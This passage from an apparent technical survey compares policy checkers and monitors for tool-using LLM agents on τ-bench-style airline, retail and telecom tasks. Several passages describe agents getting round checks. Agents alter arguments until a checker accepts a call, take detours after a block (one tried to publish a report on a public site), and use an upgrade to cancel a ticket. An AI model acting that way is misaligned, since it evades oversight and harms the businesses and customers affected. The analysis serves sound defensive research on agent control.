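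The second test used 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures how well models call functions. A check on the form of each call never flagged anything. Agents succeeded on 52.5% of tasks without the check and 51.0% with it, a difference that roughly indicates how much scores vary when a check does nothing. Agents on BFCL mostly fail by calling functions in the wrong order or misjudging the current state, and the functions generally return an error for a bad call. The test provides little evidence about policy checks because the tasks had no forbidden actions to catch.

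For a code check to raise the success rate, the tool must be permissive, the rule must depend only on the call and the records, and the agent must actually break the rule. Reddy and colleagues tried five checks on WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks with permissive tools, but only one fired because the tasks rarely give an agent reason to break a rule. A company could still want such checks to prevent a rare but serious mistake, but they are unlikely to raise its success rate noticeably.

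If a company controls the tool, it can also put the rule in the tool's code. The agent then gets an error whenever it proposes a forbidden call, so the workflow doesn't need a separate check. For example, the airline's cancellation tool could test the purchase date and cabin before it changes anything.

### ToolGuard: code generated from the policy

Writing four checks by hand is quick, but a company with hundreds of rules would want to automate the work. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, an IBM Research system that does this.

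ToolGuard works in two stages before the agent serves any customers. In the first, a language model reads the policy and lists the rules that apply to each tool, along with the passages they come from. It also writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that break it. A person can correct this list. In the second stage, a model turns the examples into software tests and writes a function for each rule. It rewrites the function until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.

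When the agent later proposes a call, ToolGuard runs all the functions for that tool. They can read the call's arguments and the conversation, and look up records with read-only tools. If a function finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

Both stages introduce errors. GPT-4o, the best model at the first stage, found 77% of the policy passages that belonged to each tool, and 12% of the passages it listed didn't belong. It did worse when the researchers padded the policy with irrelevant text, which a real company's documents might also contain. Zwerdling and colleagues point out that missing passages are the bigger problem, because a human reviewer can delete a wrong rule more easily than notice a missing one.

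For the second stage, they wrote 61 tests of their own, covering the six tools that change records. GPT-4.1's code passed 82% of the tests on average when the model worked from a list of rules made by people, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's list. GPT-4o's code passed only 31%. The functions failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, usually because they contained invented code that kept them from finishing. In use, such a function would block changes that customers are entitled to.

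*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence* then tested an agent on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. With the code checks, average success rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the chance of success in all ten trials rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Reminding the agent of the policy before every action raised that chance only to 27.3%, which is some evidence that the code did more than a reminder. But the 22 tasks don't measure how often the code blocks permitted changes, since none of them requires a permitted change.

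*NOMOS* also argues that passing the generated tests doesn't show that the code handles cases the tests leave out. The tests also come from the same reading of the policy as the code. If the model misreads the policy to mean that every insured ticket qualifies for cancellation, it will write a test based on that misreading, and the wrong function will pass.

### ToolGuard with newer agents

Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks, including the 26 that call for a permitted change. GPT 5.4 wrote the functions from a list of rules that people had prepared. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved in all four trials, without and with ToolGuard.

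| Agent | All 50 tasks | 24 refusal tasks | 26 action tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 23 → 26 | 18 → 21 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 → 29 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 → 22 | 18 → 19 | 6 → 3 |

All three agents refused more reliably with ToolGuard, but Claude and Gemini lost more on action tasks than they gained on refusals. Pass^4 fell from 0.72 to 0.58 for Claude and from 0.48 to 0.44 for Gemini. Average success fell for all three agents, by 6.5 points for GPT 5.4, 23 for Claude and 19 for Gemini.

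The code was far too strict. It rejected 71% to 79% of the state-changing calls that the agents proposed. Claude made 168 changes without ToolGuard and 59 with it. The code still didn't catch every forbidden change. On refusal tasks, it let through 11 of the 16 state-changing calls that Gemini proposed, though some of these may not have been violations, because Kang and colleagues label calls by task.

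The comparison is somewhat unfair to ToolGuard. Its functions are designed to receive the conversation, but Kang and colleagues ran them without it, so the functions could not tell whether a customer had said "yes". Kang and colleagues were also comparing ToolGuard with their own system, PolicyGuard. Still, the missing conversation probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the functions already failed many tests on permitted requests in the original study.

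ToolGuard also increased the share of executed changes that lacked a required lookup, from 14.7% to 35.5% with Claude. Kang and colleagues suspect that agents alter the arguments and try again until the code accepts the call. Another possible reason is that ToolGuard's functions look up the records themselves, so they can approve a correct change even if the agent never looked. A builder who cares about the agent's procedure needs a separate rule for it, like Reddy and colleagues' check that the agent has read the record.

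### When the written policy is incomplete

In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write checks from the telecom and retail policies of τ²-Bench. Their main agent was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model. In the first telecom test, the agent had no customer to talk to, but it had all the tools and received the customer's information at the start.

| Checks | Success on telecom tasks |
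|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the policy | 42.1% |
| Plus rules found by reading some of the agent's runs | 71.1% |
| Plus a list of the tool calls the task should need | 87.7% |

Rules from the policy account for only 10 of the 55.5 points. Much of the rest came from filling gaps in the policy. For example, the policy allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark's answer required exactly 2 GB. A check that applied the written rule would have let the agent add 1 GB and fail the task.

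In the last step, a small language model reads the task and works out which tool calls it should need, and a check then tests whether the agent has made them. This can catch missing calls, but it also gives the agent much of the solution. In the harder telecom test, with a simulated customer, the policy rules alone raised success from 24.6% to 41.2%.

On retail tasks, success rose from 34.2% to 44.7% with rules from the policy and earlier runs. Reddy and colleagues found no gain from their retail checks, but their eight tasks were too few to exclude a gain of this size. Checks may therefore help even when tools enforce rules themselves. The retail tools leave some rules unenforced, and a check can give the agent clearer advice than the tool's error message.

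### Rules for a logic solver

Another approach is to write the policy as statements in formal logic and leave the reasoning to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true at once. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) used the Z3 solver for the airline policy.

Let C stand for "the agent may cancel", and let W, A, B and I stand for the four conditions: booked within 24 hours, cancelled by the airline, business class, and insurance that covers the reason. The policy means that cancelling requires at least one of them:

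C → (W ∨ A ∨ B ∨ I)

To test a proposed cancellation, the software adds the facts of the case and the statement C. For last week's ticket, all four conditions are false, so C contradicts the rule. The solver detects the contradiction, and the software blocks the call.

One automatic translation got the arrow the wrong way round. It said, in effect:

W → C

This allows a cancellation within 24 hours but doesn't forbid one afterwards. W is false for last week's ticket, and "if W, then C" is true whenever W is false, so the solver finds no contradiction and the tool cancels the ticket. In ordinary English, "you can cancel within 24 hours" implies that you can't cancel later, but a solver doesn't draw that conclusion unless somebody writes it down.

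Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the policy. A language model working alone produced code with syntax errors. When it could see the solver's error messages, it produced code that ran but left out many essential rules. A commercial tool from Amazon then wrote about 600 lines, which a language model judged to cover around 95% of the policy. This version contained the reversed cancellation rule, so a high coverage score doesn't rule out serious errors. For the final version, the researchers gave the tool more detailed instructions and corrected the result by hand. They found some of the loose rules by running the benchmark and then fixed them, so the final rules may perform better on these tasks than on new ones.

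The solver is exact, but its facts come from a language model, GPT-4o, which reads each call's arguments and the conversation and fills in values such as the booking time. (Kang and colleagues list this system as seeing only the arguments, but Winston and colleagues say it also reads the conversation.) If GPT-4o gets the booking time wrong, the solver will correctly apply the rules to a false fact. A missing fact counts in the call's favour, because the solver checks only whether some way of filling the gaps would satisfy the rules. If GPT-4o leaves the insurance blank, the solver can treat the customer as insured.

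GPT-4.1 attempted the 50 airline tasks four times each. With the solver, the share of its state-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%, but it also made fewer of the correct changes, and overall success improved only slightly. Its results became more consistent across attempts. Its score fell by 26% between Pass^1 and Pass^4, compared with 40% without the solver.

### Checking the plan before the agent starts

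The checks described so far run when the agent proposes a call. In Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, a language model first writes a plan as a short program, and a verifier called Dafny checks every path through the program against the rules.

Suppose the plan for a cancellation is to read the booking, work out its age, and cancel if it is less than 24 hours old. Dafny rejects this plan because no step checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes completely, Soteria continues with the best one and warns the agent about the rules that Dafny could not confirm.

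During the conversation, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart, which shrinks as the agent completes the steps. The agent can depart from the plan, but a monitor checks every call against the same rules and blocks violations. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way to proceed.

Checking a plan can also enforce rules about what must happen later. In one set of tasks, an agent must read a file back after writing it. A check on the write call can't enforce this, because the read hasn't happened yet. Dafny can reject a plan that leaves out the read.

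He et al. tested four models on the airline and retail tasks and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs that involve files and documents. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without any checks and with Soteria.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% → 60% | 27% → 35% | 12% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% → 62% | 38% → 46% | 14% → 16% |
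| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% → 70% | 39% → 56% | 16% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% → 88% | 54% → 90% | 30% → 19% |

The airline and retail gains are large, especially for Opus. On Toolathlon, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria.

*SOTERIA* emphasises a different measure, which counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking any rule. By that measure, Opus rose from 52% to 88% on airline tasks, and every model improved on Toolathlon. But Soteria's monitor enforces the same rules that are used for scoring, so Soteria can't lose points for a violation, while every other system can. The claim of 100% compliance has the same limitation. None of the 24 airline rules requires the customer to confirm a change, so an agent could cancel a ticket without the customer's agreement and still count as fully compliant. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing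 the results, which may favour their system on these tasks.

The jump in retail seems to come mostly from the plan and much less from blocking bad calls, which can't make up for a call the agent never makes. Without the plan, Opus made the change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. In one case it identified the customer, looked up the order and the products, and then handed an ordinary exchange to a human colleague. With a plan that named the next step, it made the change every time.

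He and colleagues also added the components one by one on airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, an agent with an unverified plan committed 13 violations. Verifying the plans reduced this to 10, building them from ready-made parts raised it to 12, and adding the monitor reduced it to zero. With Gemini 3 Flash, the numbers were 27, 24, 22 and zero. Verifying the plan apparently prevented few violations, and the monitor, a simpler check before each call, prevented most of them.

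Most of these results come from a single run per task. He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts per plan instead of eight. Soteria completed 50.8% of the tasks without a violation. AgentSpec, an earlier system that only monitors calls, completed 48.0% with rules adapted from Soteria's. The gap was 10 points in the single run with eight attempts. The lower limit on attempts may partly explain why the gap shrank, but chance could easily produce a gap of 3 points.

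### How much of a policy can code cover?

The main objection to code checks is that many rules depend on facts no database contains. A check given only the tool call can't decide 29 of the 43 airline requirements. The list by Kang and colleagues shows that 10 of those 29 need only a database lookup, such as the rule that a customer can't remove checked bags, so a program with database access could decide 24 of the 43. The other 19 depend on what the customer and the agent said.

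Checks on tool calls also can't enforce rules about what the agent says, such as the airline's ban on subjective recommendations. *NOMOS* excludes such rules.

Even a rule that code can check may change when it is written as code. It can become looser. For example, the policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but Soteria's rule about the amount accepts either figure without checking which event occurred, so an agent could pay double for a delay and pass. A rule can also become stricter. People reviewed and corrected the 45 rules in *LEANGUARD*, two of which go further than the written policy. *LEANGUARD* counts the calls that these two rules stop separately from violations of the policy itself.

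Formal proof doesn't remove this problem. Bhat and colleagues also generated checks in the proof language Lean, with a proof that each check matches a formal statement of its rule. These did nearly as well as checks that people had validated (83.8% against 87.7% on the telecom tasks). But a person still has to compare the formal statement with the policy, because if the statement reversed a cancellation rule, the proof would still succeed.

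Sometimes it isn't clear how a policy should be translated into code. In one airline task, an unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agent upgraded a ticket to business class and then cancelled it, since business tickets qualify for cancellation. According to He and colleagues, this is an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But the benchmark gave the run full marks, which it does only when the final database matches the answer key, so its designers evidently expected the upgrade. Soteria's own cancellation rule wouldn't stop the workaround, because it accepts any business-class ticket. The airline has to decide whether to allow the workaround before anyone can write this rule as code.

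Kang and colleagues argue that, because of these difficulties, a language model should read the original policy at the moment of decision. This avoids errors from translating the policy into code, though the model may still misread it. They also note that a builder can combine the two methods. The airline could use code to check the purchase date and a language model to check the customer's confirmation.

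### A mistake that repeats can be found

One clear advantage of code checks over a language model is that the same call and the same records always produce the same verdict. That verdict can still be wrong, and a mistaken rule will turn away the same kind of customer every time. With ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 29 of 50 airline tasks in all four trials, 20 in none, and one in a single trial.

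But a developer can find that mistake and fix it for good. Reddy and colleagues' bag check was wrong in 40 of 42 blocks, and a comparison with the correct solutions exposed it at once. The developer can read the function, correct it, and rerun it on the same 42 calls to see whether the false blocks are gone. If the checker is a language model, a new instruction might fix those cases but change the verdict on others, and the developer would have trouble knowing which without retesting them all. The advantage is smaller for a system like Winston and colleagues', where a language model supplies the facts, because the solver repeats its verdict only if the model extracts the same values again.

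## Is it enough to check only the actions that change something?

Most of the checkers described so far run only when the agent proposes a state-changing call, not when it looks something up or messages the customer. This keeps the number of checks low, and some evidence suggests that failed runs usually go wrong at state-changing calls. But an agent can break a procedure before it proposes any such call, and some procedures never require one.

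### The case for checking only state-changing calls

In the τ-bench runs that Cuadron and colleagues analysed, only 14–18% of the agents' steps were state-changing calls. To find out whether these steps mattered more than the others, they counted the state-changing calls in each run and in a successful solution to the same task. The absolute difference between the two counts is the run's state-changing deviation. If the solution's only state-changing call is a cancellation, an agent that cancels two bookings has a deviation of 1, and so does an agent that cancels none. The read-only deviation is the same measure for read-only calls.

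They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of success, p, depends on the two deviations:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × (state-changing deviation) + β₂ × (read-only deviation)

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Each additional deviation multiplies those odds by the odds ratio, e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, β₁ is −3.32, which gives state-changing deviations an odds ratio of 0.04. One more of these would cut the odds from 4 to 0.16, and the chance of success from 80% to about 14%. Read-only deviations have an odds ratio of 0.81, so one more would lower the chance of success only to 76%.

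| Agent | Tasks | Odds ratio, state-changing | Odds ratio, read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. All six state-changing estimates are clearly below 1, but chance could explain three of the six read-only ones. (The summary of *SABER* gives a maximum cut in the odds of 92% for airline and 96% for retail, but its results table has these the other way round.)

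### Why the regression does not prove cause

Cuadron and colleagues conclude that failures come mainly from errors in state-changing steps. The association is strong, but much of it follows from how τ-bench scores the final database. An extra or missing change almost always makes that database wrong, and a lookup can't alter it, so the regression result is what we would expect.

The regression can also attribute a failure to the wrong step. Suppose an agent doesn't read a booking and therefore cancels a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The missing lookup caused the failure, but the run has both a lookup deviation and a state-changing deviation. Because the regression estimates the effect of lookup deviations while holding state-changing deviations fixed, it attributes the failure to the cancellation.

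Counting calls hides other differences. An agent that cancels the wrong booking makes the correct number of changes, so its deviation is zero even though the run fails. A harmless extra flight search counts the same as a missing check of the purchase date, so lookups overall look less important than some of them are. Difficult tasks may also produce both more deviations and more failures without one causing the other.

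Finally, the deviation includes changes the agent should have made but didn't, which a checker can't catch. The odds ratios therefore overstate how much checking state-changing calls could achieve.

A better argument for checking state-changing calls, which doesn't depend on the regression, is that they are the last chance to prevent damage. If the agent is about to cancel a ticket by mistake, a check can still stop the cancellation, whatever caused the mistake.

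### SABER's reminders and confirmations

The system that Cuadron and colleagues built, SABER, acts mainly at state-changing calls. A second model, the helper, does three things:

- It gives the agent a short summary of the relevant rules just before a state-changing call.
- It describes the proposed call to the customer in plain language, with its conditions and effects, and asks for confirmation.
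- It summarises earlier parts of the conversation and keeps only those relevant to the customer's latest message.

In the second part, which Cuadron and colleagues call "verification", the simulated customer, played by Claude Sonnet 4, answers the question. No one compares the call with the policy at this point. A customer can notice that the agent has picked the wrong flight or credit card, but someone who wants to cancel a non-cancellable ticket will say yes. The airline policy requires confirmation, so SABER does help the agent follow procedure, but it doesn't protect the airline from a forbidden request.

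After the customer replies, the agent's next action runs without another confirmation. This prevents an endless loop of questions. But if the customer rejects a call and the agent proposes a different one, the new call runs before the customer sees it.

The ablation used Qwen3-Thinking-235B on τ-Bench Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark:

| Tasks | Agent alone | With reminders | With user confirmation | With both |
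|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Retail | 66.9% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

On airline tasks, reminders alone added 10.0 points, confirmation alone added 10.7, and the two together added 20.7. The combined gain is exactly the sum of the separate gains, although Cuadron and colleagues call it synergy. Reminders and confirmation apparently correct different errors, which makes sense if reminders help the agent apply the rules and confirmation helps it understand what the customer wants.

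On retail tasks, using both parts worked slightly less well than using either alone. Each score is an average over three runs, so chance could explain a difference of 3 points. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that scores were already near the benchmark's limit. This explanation is not very convincing, because they had corrected the answer key and more than a fifth of the runs with both parts still failed.

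The ablation can't show how much the third part, the summaries of earlier conversation, contributed, because every version included them. The choice of helper also mattered. The gain of roughly 20 points on airline tasks came from pairing Qwen3-Thinking with Qwen3-Instruct, a related model without the same reasoning training. When Qwen3-Thinking acted as its own helper, the gain was only about 10 points.

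Some of the gains stated in the paper's text don't match its results table. The text reports a gain of 3.1 points for GPT-5 on the original retail tasks, but the table shows a fall from 77.1% to 76.5%. GPT-5 did gain 3.1 points on the corrected airline tasks, so the two results may have been mixed up. Claude Sonnet 4 also did slightly worse with SABER on the corrected retail tasks, falling from 82.3% to 81.0%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs where only the reminders could be used, Qwen3-Thinking's gain is about 4 points in the text and 2.5 in the table. SABER did improve the airline results, sometimes by a lot, but the claim that it helps consistently is too strong.

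### Errors that happen before any change

In the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, a check on the agent's state-changing calls can miss changes the customer makes. Barres and colleagues gave the customer 30 tools for the phone, half of which change its settings. The agent has six tools that change the company's records, and many repairs need none of them.

A checker that runs only before the agent's state-changing calls can miss a broken procedure. For example, when a customer can't get online, a support manual might require the agent to diagnose the fault, give the instruction that fits it, and then have the customer test the connection again. The agent might instead tell the customer to reset the phone's network settings and restart it before asking what the status bar shows. This breaks the procedure, but the checker never runs because the agent only writes a message and the customer makes the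 change.

*PolicyGuide*, by the researchers who built PolicyGuard, measures how common such rules are. It separates requirements that an agent can meet in any order before a change from those that fix the order of steps. For example, an airline agent must read the booking and ask for the customer's reason before it cancels, but it can do those two things in either order. A telecom agent, however, must run a diagnosis before it suggests a repair. Only 2 of the 43 airline requirements and 1 of the 28 retail requirements depend on order, compared with 27 of the 50 telecom requirements. Of those 27, 20 come from the troubleshooting manual.

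A check on state-changing calls could cover some of the 27. Under one rule, the agent may lift a line's suspension only after the customer has paid all overdue bills, and a checker can test this when the agent proposes to lift it. But other rules apply after a change. For example, once the agent has taken a payment, it must confirm that the bill counts as paid before telling the customer so. A check that runs before the payment can't determine whether the agent will do this.

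Kang and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard would also not catch an agent that promises a refund and never issues it.

Missing lookups can matter a lot in longer tasks. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare workflows, agents have to look up the relevant policies in a handbook. Across 6,750 runs, they opened on average only 29.3% of the policies that the correct solution relied on. The share was 18.5% in runs that failed because the agent broke a policy and 66.4% in runs that failed because the agent invented information, so agents in the second group had often read the right policy and then contradicted it.

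This suggests, but doesn't prove, that agents break rules partly because they never read them. The figure was even lower, 14.0%, for runs that failed because of errors in using tools. Some agents may have read little because their runs went wrong early.

### The coverage theorem

*PolicyGuide* states the objection to checking only state-changing calls as a theorem. A partial run is a sequence of events, and it is valid if the agent can still complete it without breaking the procedure. A first deviation is a message or tool call by the agent that makes a valid partial run invalid.

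Let D be the set of all first deviations that could occur, and let C be the set of those that the checker examines before they take effect. Assume that the checker is perfect, so it lets an event through exactly when the run stays valid, and that nothing it rejects can happen. The theorem says that every run is then guaranteed to stay valid if and only if

C = D

The proof has two parts. First, suppose the checker examines every first deviation. The run is valid at the start, and nothing the customer says or a tool returns counts as a violation by the agent. Each action the agent takes either keeps the run valid or is a first deviation, which the checker stops, so the run stays valid after every step.

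Suppose the checker doesn't examine a step where a run could first deviate. A perfect checker allows all the valid steps before it, so a run can reach that point, and the agent can then deviate unchecked. No later step can repair the run, because a run counts as valid only if it was valid at every earlier point.

In the telecom example, the agent first deviates when it tells the customer to reset the phone before doing any diagnosis. A check that runs only on state-changing calls doesn't examine messages, so this deviation is in D but not in C. If the agent later proposes a change to the customer's account, the check may detect the missing diagnosis and block the change, but the customer has already reset the phone.

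In the airline example, by contrast, an agent that hasn't read the booking breaks the rule only when it cancels, because it can still read the booking before then. The first deviation is the state-changing call itself, so a check at that point is early enough. Reddy and colleagues' rule against changing an unread record, described earlier, works this way. The theorem therefore shows that a check on state-changing calls misses a skipped step when the violation takes effect before the call, not that it misses every skipped step.

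The theorem is close to a definition, since a checker can't stop something it doesn't examine. It doesn't cover how often agents deviate or how well a real checker would judge their messages. Its main use is in deciding where to put checks. For each rule, a builder can find the first action that breaks it and put the check before that action.

### How PolicyGuide follows a procedure

PolicyGuide is designed to catch such errors by following the whole conversation. Before the agent serves any customers, GPT 5.4 turns the policy and the list of tools into a workflow graph. Its nodes are steps, such as identifying the customer, and its arrows show which step comes next. Each node has a condition that must hold before the agent moves on. Every permitted state-changing tool has a node that authorises its use, with the required steps before it and a check of the result after it. The telecom graph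 has 127 nodes. The researchers compared the graphs with the policies by hand but did not edit the graphs.

The checker, a language model separate from the agent, runs after each customer message and before the agent responds. It receives the policy, the graph, the conversation and a stored record of how far each of the customer's requests has got. It starts at the stored position and checks each node's condition against the conversation, in order, until it finds one that is not satisfied. It then sends the agent instructions for that node, and the software stores the new position.

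Suppose a customer reports that mobile data isn't working, and the agent has already identified the customer and confirmed that the phone has a signal. The checker moves past the nodes for those two steps and reaches one that requires a speed test. The conversation contains no test result, so the checker stops and tells the agent to ask the customer to run the test. When the customer replies with a result, the checker resumes at the speed test without having to work out its place in the procedure again.

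The stored position is especially useful when a customer asks for several things at once. If a customer who needs a repair also wants to pay a bill, the checker keeps a separate position for the payment and combines the instructions for both requests. If the model had to work all of this out from the conversation, it might lose track of its position in a long repair.

The software also intercepts state-changing calls that the graph has not yet authorised. It removes the call before it runs and requests new instructions from the checker, but only once after each customer message. If the agent ignores the instructions and immediately repeats the call, the call runs. When the researchers forced agents to repeat an unauthorised call or make several more, all 182 calls ran. The software still blocked repeated unauthorised attempts to transfer the customer to a human.

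PolicyGuide doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it gives advice about messages but doesn't block them, and because the agent can take several steps between two customer messages. *PolicyGuide* says this and treats its results as evidence of fewer errors, not as a guarantee.

### What following the procedure achieved

The table shows Pass^4 with GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker. The two papers split the telecom tasks into refusal and action tasks differently, with 88 refusal tasks in one and 43 in the other, so only the overall figures are comparable.

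| Domain | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |

On telecom tasks, PolicyGuide scored 41 points higher than PolicyGuard, with a 95% interval of 30 to 53. In the other two domains, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with where order matters, since more than half of the telecom requirements depend on order and hardly any of the others do. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on airline tasks, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide both scored 0.78.

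Without a checker, the telecom agent succeeded in 38.4% of single attempts, which left a lot of room to improve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a success rate of 98.9% for the same model on τ²-Bench telecom at its highest reasoning setting, and 64.3% with reasoning turned off. The set-ups differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable. But an agent that reasons for longer might solve most of these tasks without help, which would leave PolicyGuide much less room to raise the success rate.

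It could still improve the procedure, which the success rate doesn't measure. Two of the researchers therefore separately wrote rules for the order of steps in each telecom task, then compared and combined them. The rules cover identification, diagnosis before repair, consent, the order of repairs and a final test. The researchers applied them to 160 runs of each version, four for each of 40 tasks. They also tested two partial versions of PolicyGuide. One puts the graph in the agent's instructions and has no separate checker. The other keeps the checker, which still runs after each customer message, but gives it the original policy instead of the graph.

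| Version | Tasks solved in all four attempts, out of 40 | Runs with the right outcome, out of 160 | Runs with the right outcome and procedure, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10 | 79 | 28 (17.5%) |
| PolicyGuard | 13 | 88 | 21 (13.1%) |
| Graph in the agent's instructions, no checker | 13 | 78 | 63 (39.4%) |
| Separate checker, no graph | 14 | 104 | 68 (42.5%) |
| PolicyGuide | 27 | 142 | 90 (56.2%) |

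PolicyGuard produced more right outcomes than the agent alone, but fewer runs in which both the outcome and the procedure were right. The seven-run difference could be chance, but there is no sign that checking state-changing calls improved the telecom procedure.

The partial versions show that outcome and procedure can improve separately. Putting the graph in the agent's instructions, with no checking, more than doubled the number of runs in which both were right but barely changed the number of right outcomes. Barres and colleagues had likewise found that a more detailed, step-by-step policy raised telecom success only slightly. A separate checker without the graph improved procedure by a similar amount and produced more right outcomes, but few additional tasks succeeded every time, and only the full version solved many more tasks reliably.

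Giving an agent a graph can also make it less reliable. On 40 retail tasks, the agent solved 23 in all four attempts without help, but only 14 with the graph in its instructions. It solved 23 with the separate checker alone and 29 with PolicyGuide. An airline shouldn't assume that a long flowchart in the prompt is an easy substitute for a checker.

Even with PolicyGuide, 52 of the 142 telecom runs with the right outcome broke at least one procedural rule. The researchers did not establish why. They wrote both PolicyGuide and the rules for judging it from the same policy documents, so any interpretation the two share could favour PolicyGuide. Independent judges with their own rules would make the result more convincing.

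### Is this checking or guidance?

PolicyGuide is partly a check. A separate model compares the conversation with the policy, requires tool results for facts that decide eligibility, and stops a first attempt at an unauthorised change. But it also gives instructions before the agent has proposed anything. When a change is ready, it gives the agent the exact arguments to use, including any amounts it has calculated. If the customer wants the cheapest option, the checker does much of the agent's job by comparing the options and identifying the cheapest.

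On the telecom tasks, this help may matter more than catching errors. When Barres and colleagues let GPT-4.1 and o4-mini control the customer's phone directly instead of guiding a customer, the models' success rates were 18 and 25 points higher than in the normal version. In the normal version, both models failed almost every task that needed more than seven actions. Agents evidently struggle to lead a customer through a long repair, and a second model that keeps track of the next step should help with this even when the agent has broken no rule.

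A checker that gives instructions can stop a correct action, as one that only blocks can, but it can also tell the agent to do the wrong thing. In ten of PolicyGuide's 18 runs with the wrong outcome, the checker told the agent to transfer the customer to a human although the policy still offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said it needed to transfer the customer but didn't make the tool call.

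The timing of the checks doesn't by itself explain the large rise in telecom reliability. The version without the graph also ran after every customer message, but it reliably solved only one more task than PolicyGuard. Earlier checks seem to have improved the procedure, since this version had 68 runs right in both respects, compared with 21 for PolicyGuard. The comparison is imperfect, because the two systems also give the checker different instructions and the version without the graph carries its notes from one turn to the next.

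A better experiment would review each of the agent's messages before the customer sees it. One version would only reject messages that break the order of steps, and another would also name the correct next step. The first would show how much of the effect comes from checking, and the difference between the two would show how much comes from guidance. None of the versions in *PolicyGuide* separates checking from guidance in this way.

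### Choosing which steps to check

An airline could reasonably begin by checking only state-changing calls, because nearly all of its required steps can wait until just before the change. But a check at that point can still miss skipped steps. *PolicyGuide* found that, in successful airline runs with PolicyGuard, 32.5% of executed changes lacked a required lookup, compared with 25.4% without a checker and 15.6% with PolicyGuide. In retail, the figures were 47.3%, 47.6% and 34.7%. To catch missing lookups, the airline may do better with a simple program that searches the conversation for the required lookups before each change.

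Some read-only calls also need a check. The retail policy allows the agent to help only one customer per conversation. If the agent looks up another customer's order and reads out the address, nothing in the database changes, but the agent can't take the information back. Anderson's reference monitor checked attempts to read data as well as to alter it, for similar reasons.

Technical support also needs checks on messages, at least those that tell the customer to change something. After a payment or a repair, another check should confirm that the agent has tested the result. In both cases the order of steps matters, and a check on the agent's next state-changing call may come too late or not at all.

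Checking every step would cover all of these cases, but it would give the checker more chances to block a correct step. Suppose a conversation has 20 steps, three of which are state-changing calls, and the checker wrongly blocks 2% of the correct steps it examines. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about 6% when it examines only the three calls and 33% when it examines all 20 steps. Unless the checker is very accurate, a builder should add checks only for lookups and messages that can break a rule by themselves.

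## What happens after an action is blocked, and what does checking cost?

After a tool call is blocked, the customer still needs an answer, so the outcome depends on what the agent does next. Each check and retry adds time and expense.

### What the agent can do next

A blocked agent may fix the problem by asking the customer a question. In one run of an airline task reported by Sah and colleagues, the agent proposed a flight change before confirming who the customer was. The checker rejected the call, and the agent apologised, asked for identification and then completed the change.

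Sometimes the agent should refuse the request after an action is blocked. In another of their runs, a customer claimed to have booked a basic economy ticket ten hours earlier, but the record showed an older purchase and no insurance. The checker stopped the cancellation. The customer insisted twice more, but the agent relied on the record and transferred the case to a human, which was the correct outcome.

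An agent can also repeat the rejected call, change its arguments until the checker accepts it, or give up on a change the policy allows. But a needless block doesn't always make the task fail. Kang and colleagues found that the agent still succeeded in all four trials of the airline task where PolicyGuard blocked nine calls, some of them wrongly.

Finally, the agent may look for another route to the same goal. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may find another scanner, or it may upload the file unscanned. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it.

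Both detours began with a technical failure, not a policy block. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, gives some evidence that agents also look for detours after a refusal. One participant refused several permission requests, then saw the agent continue with another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. None of these sources measures how often an agent responds to a block with a second violation.

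### The verifier tax study

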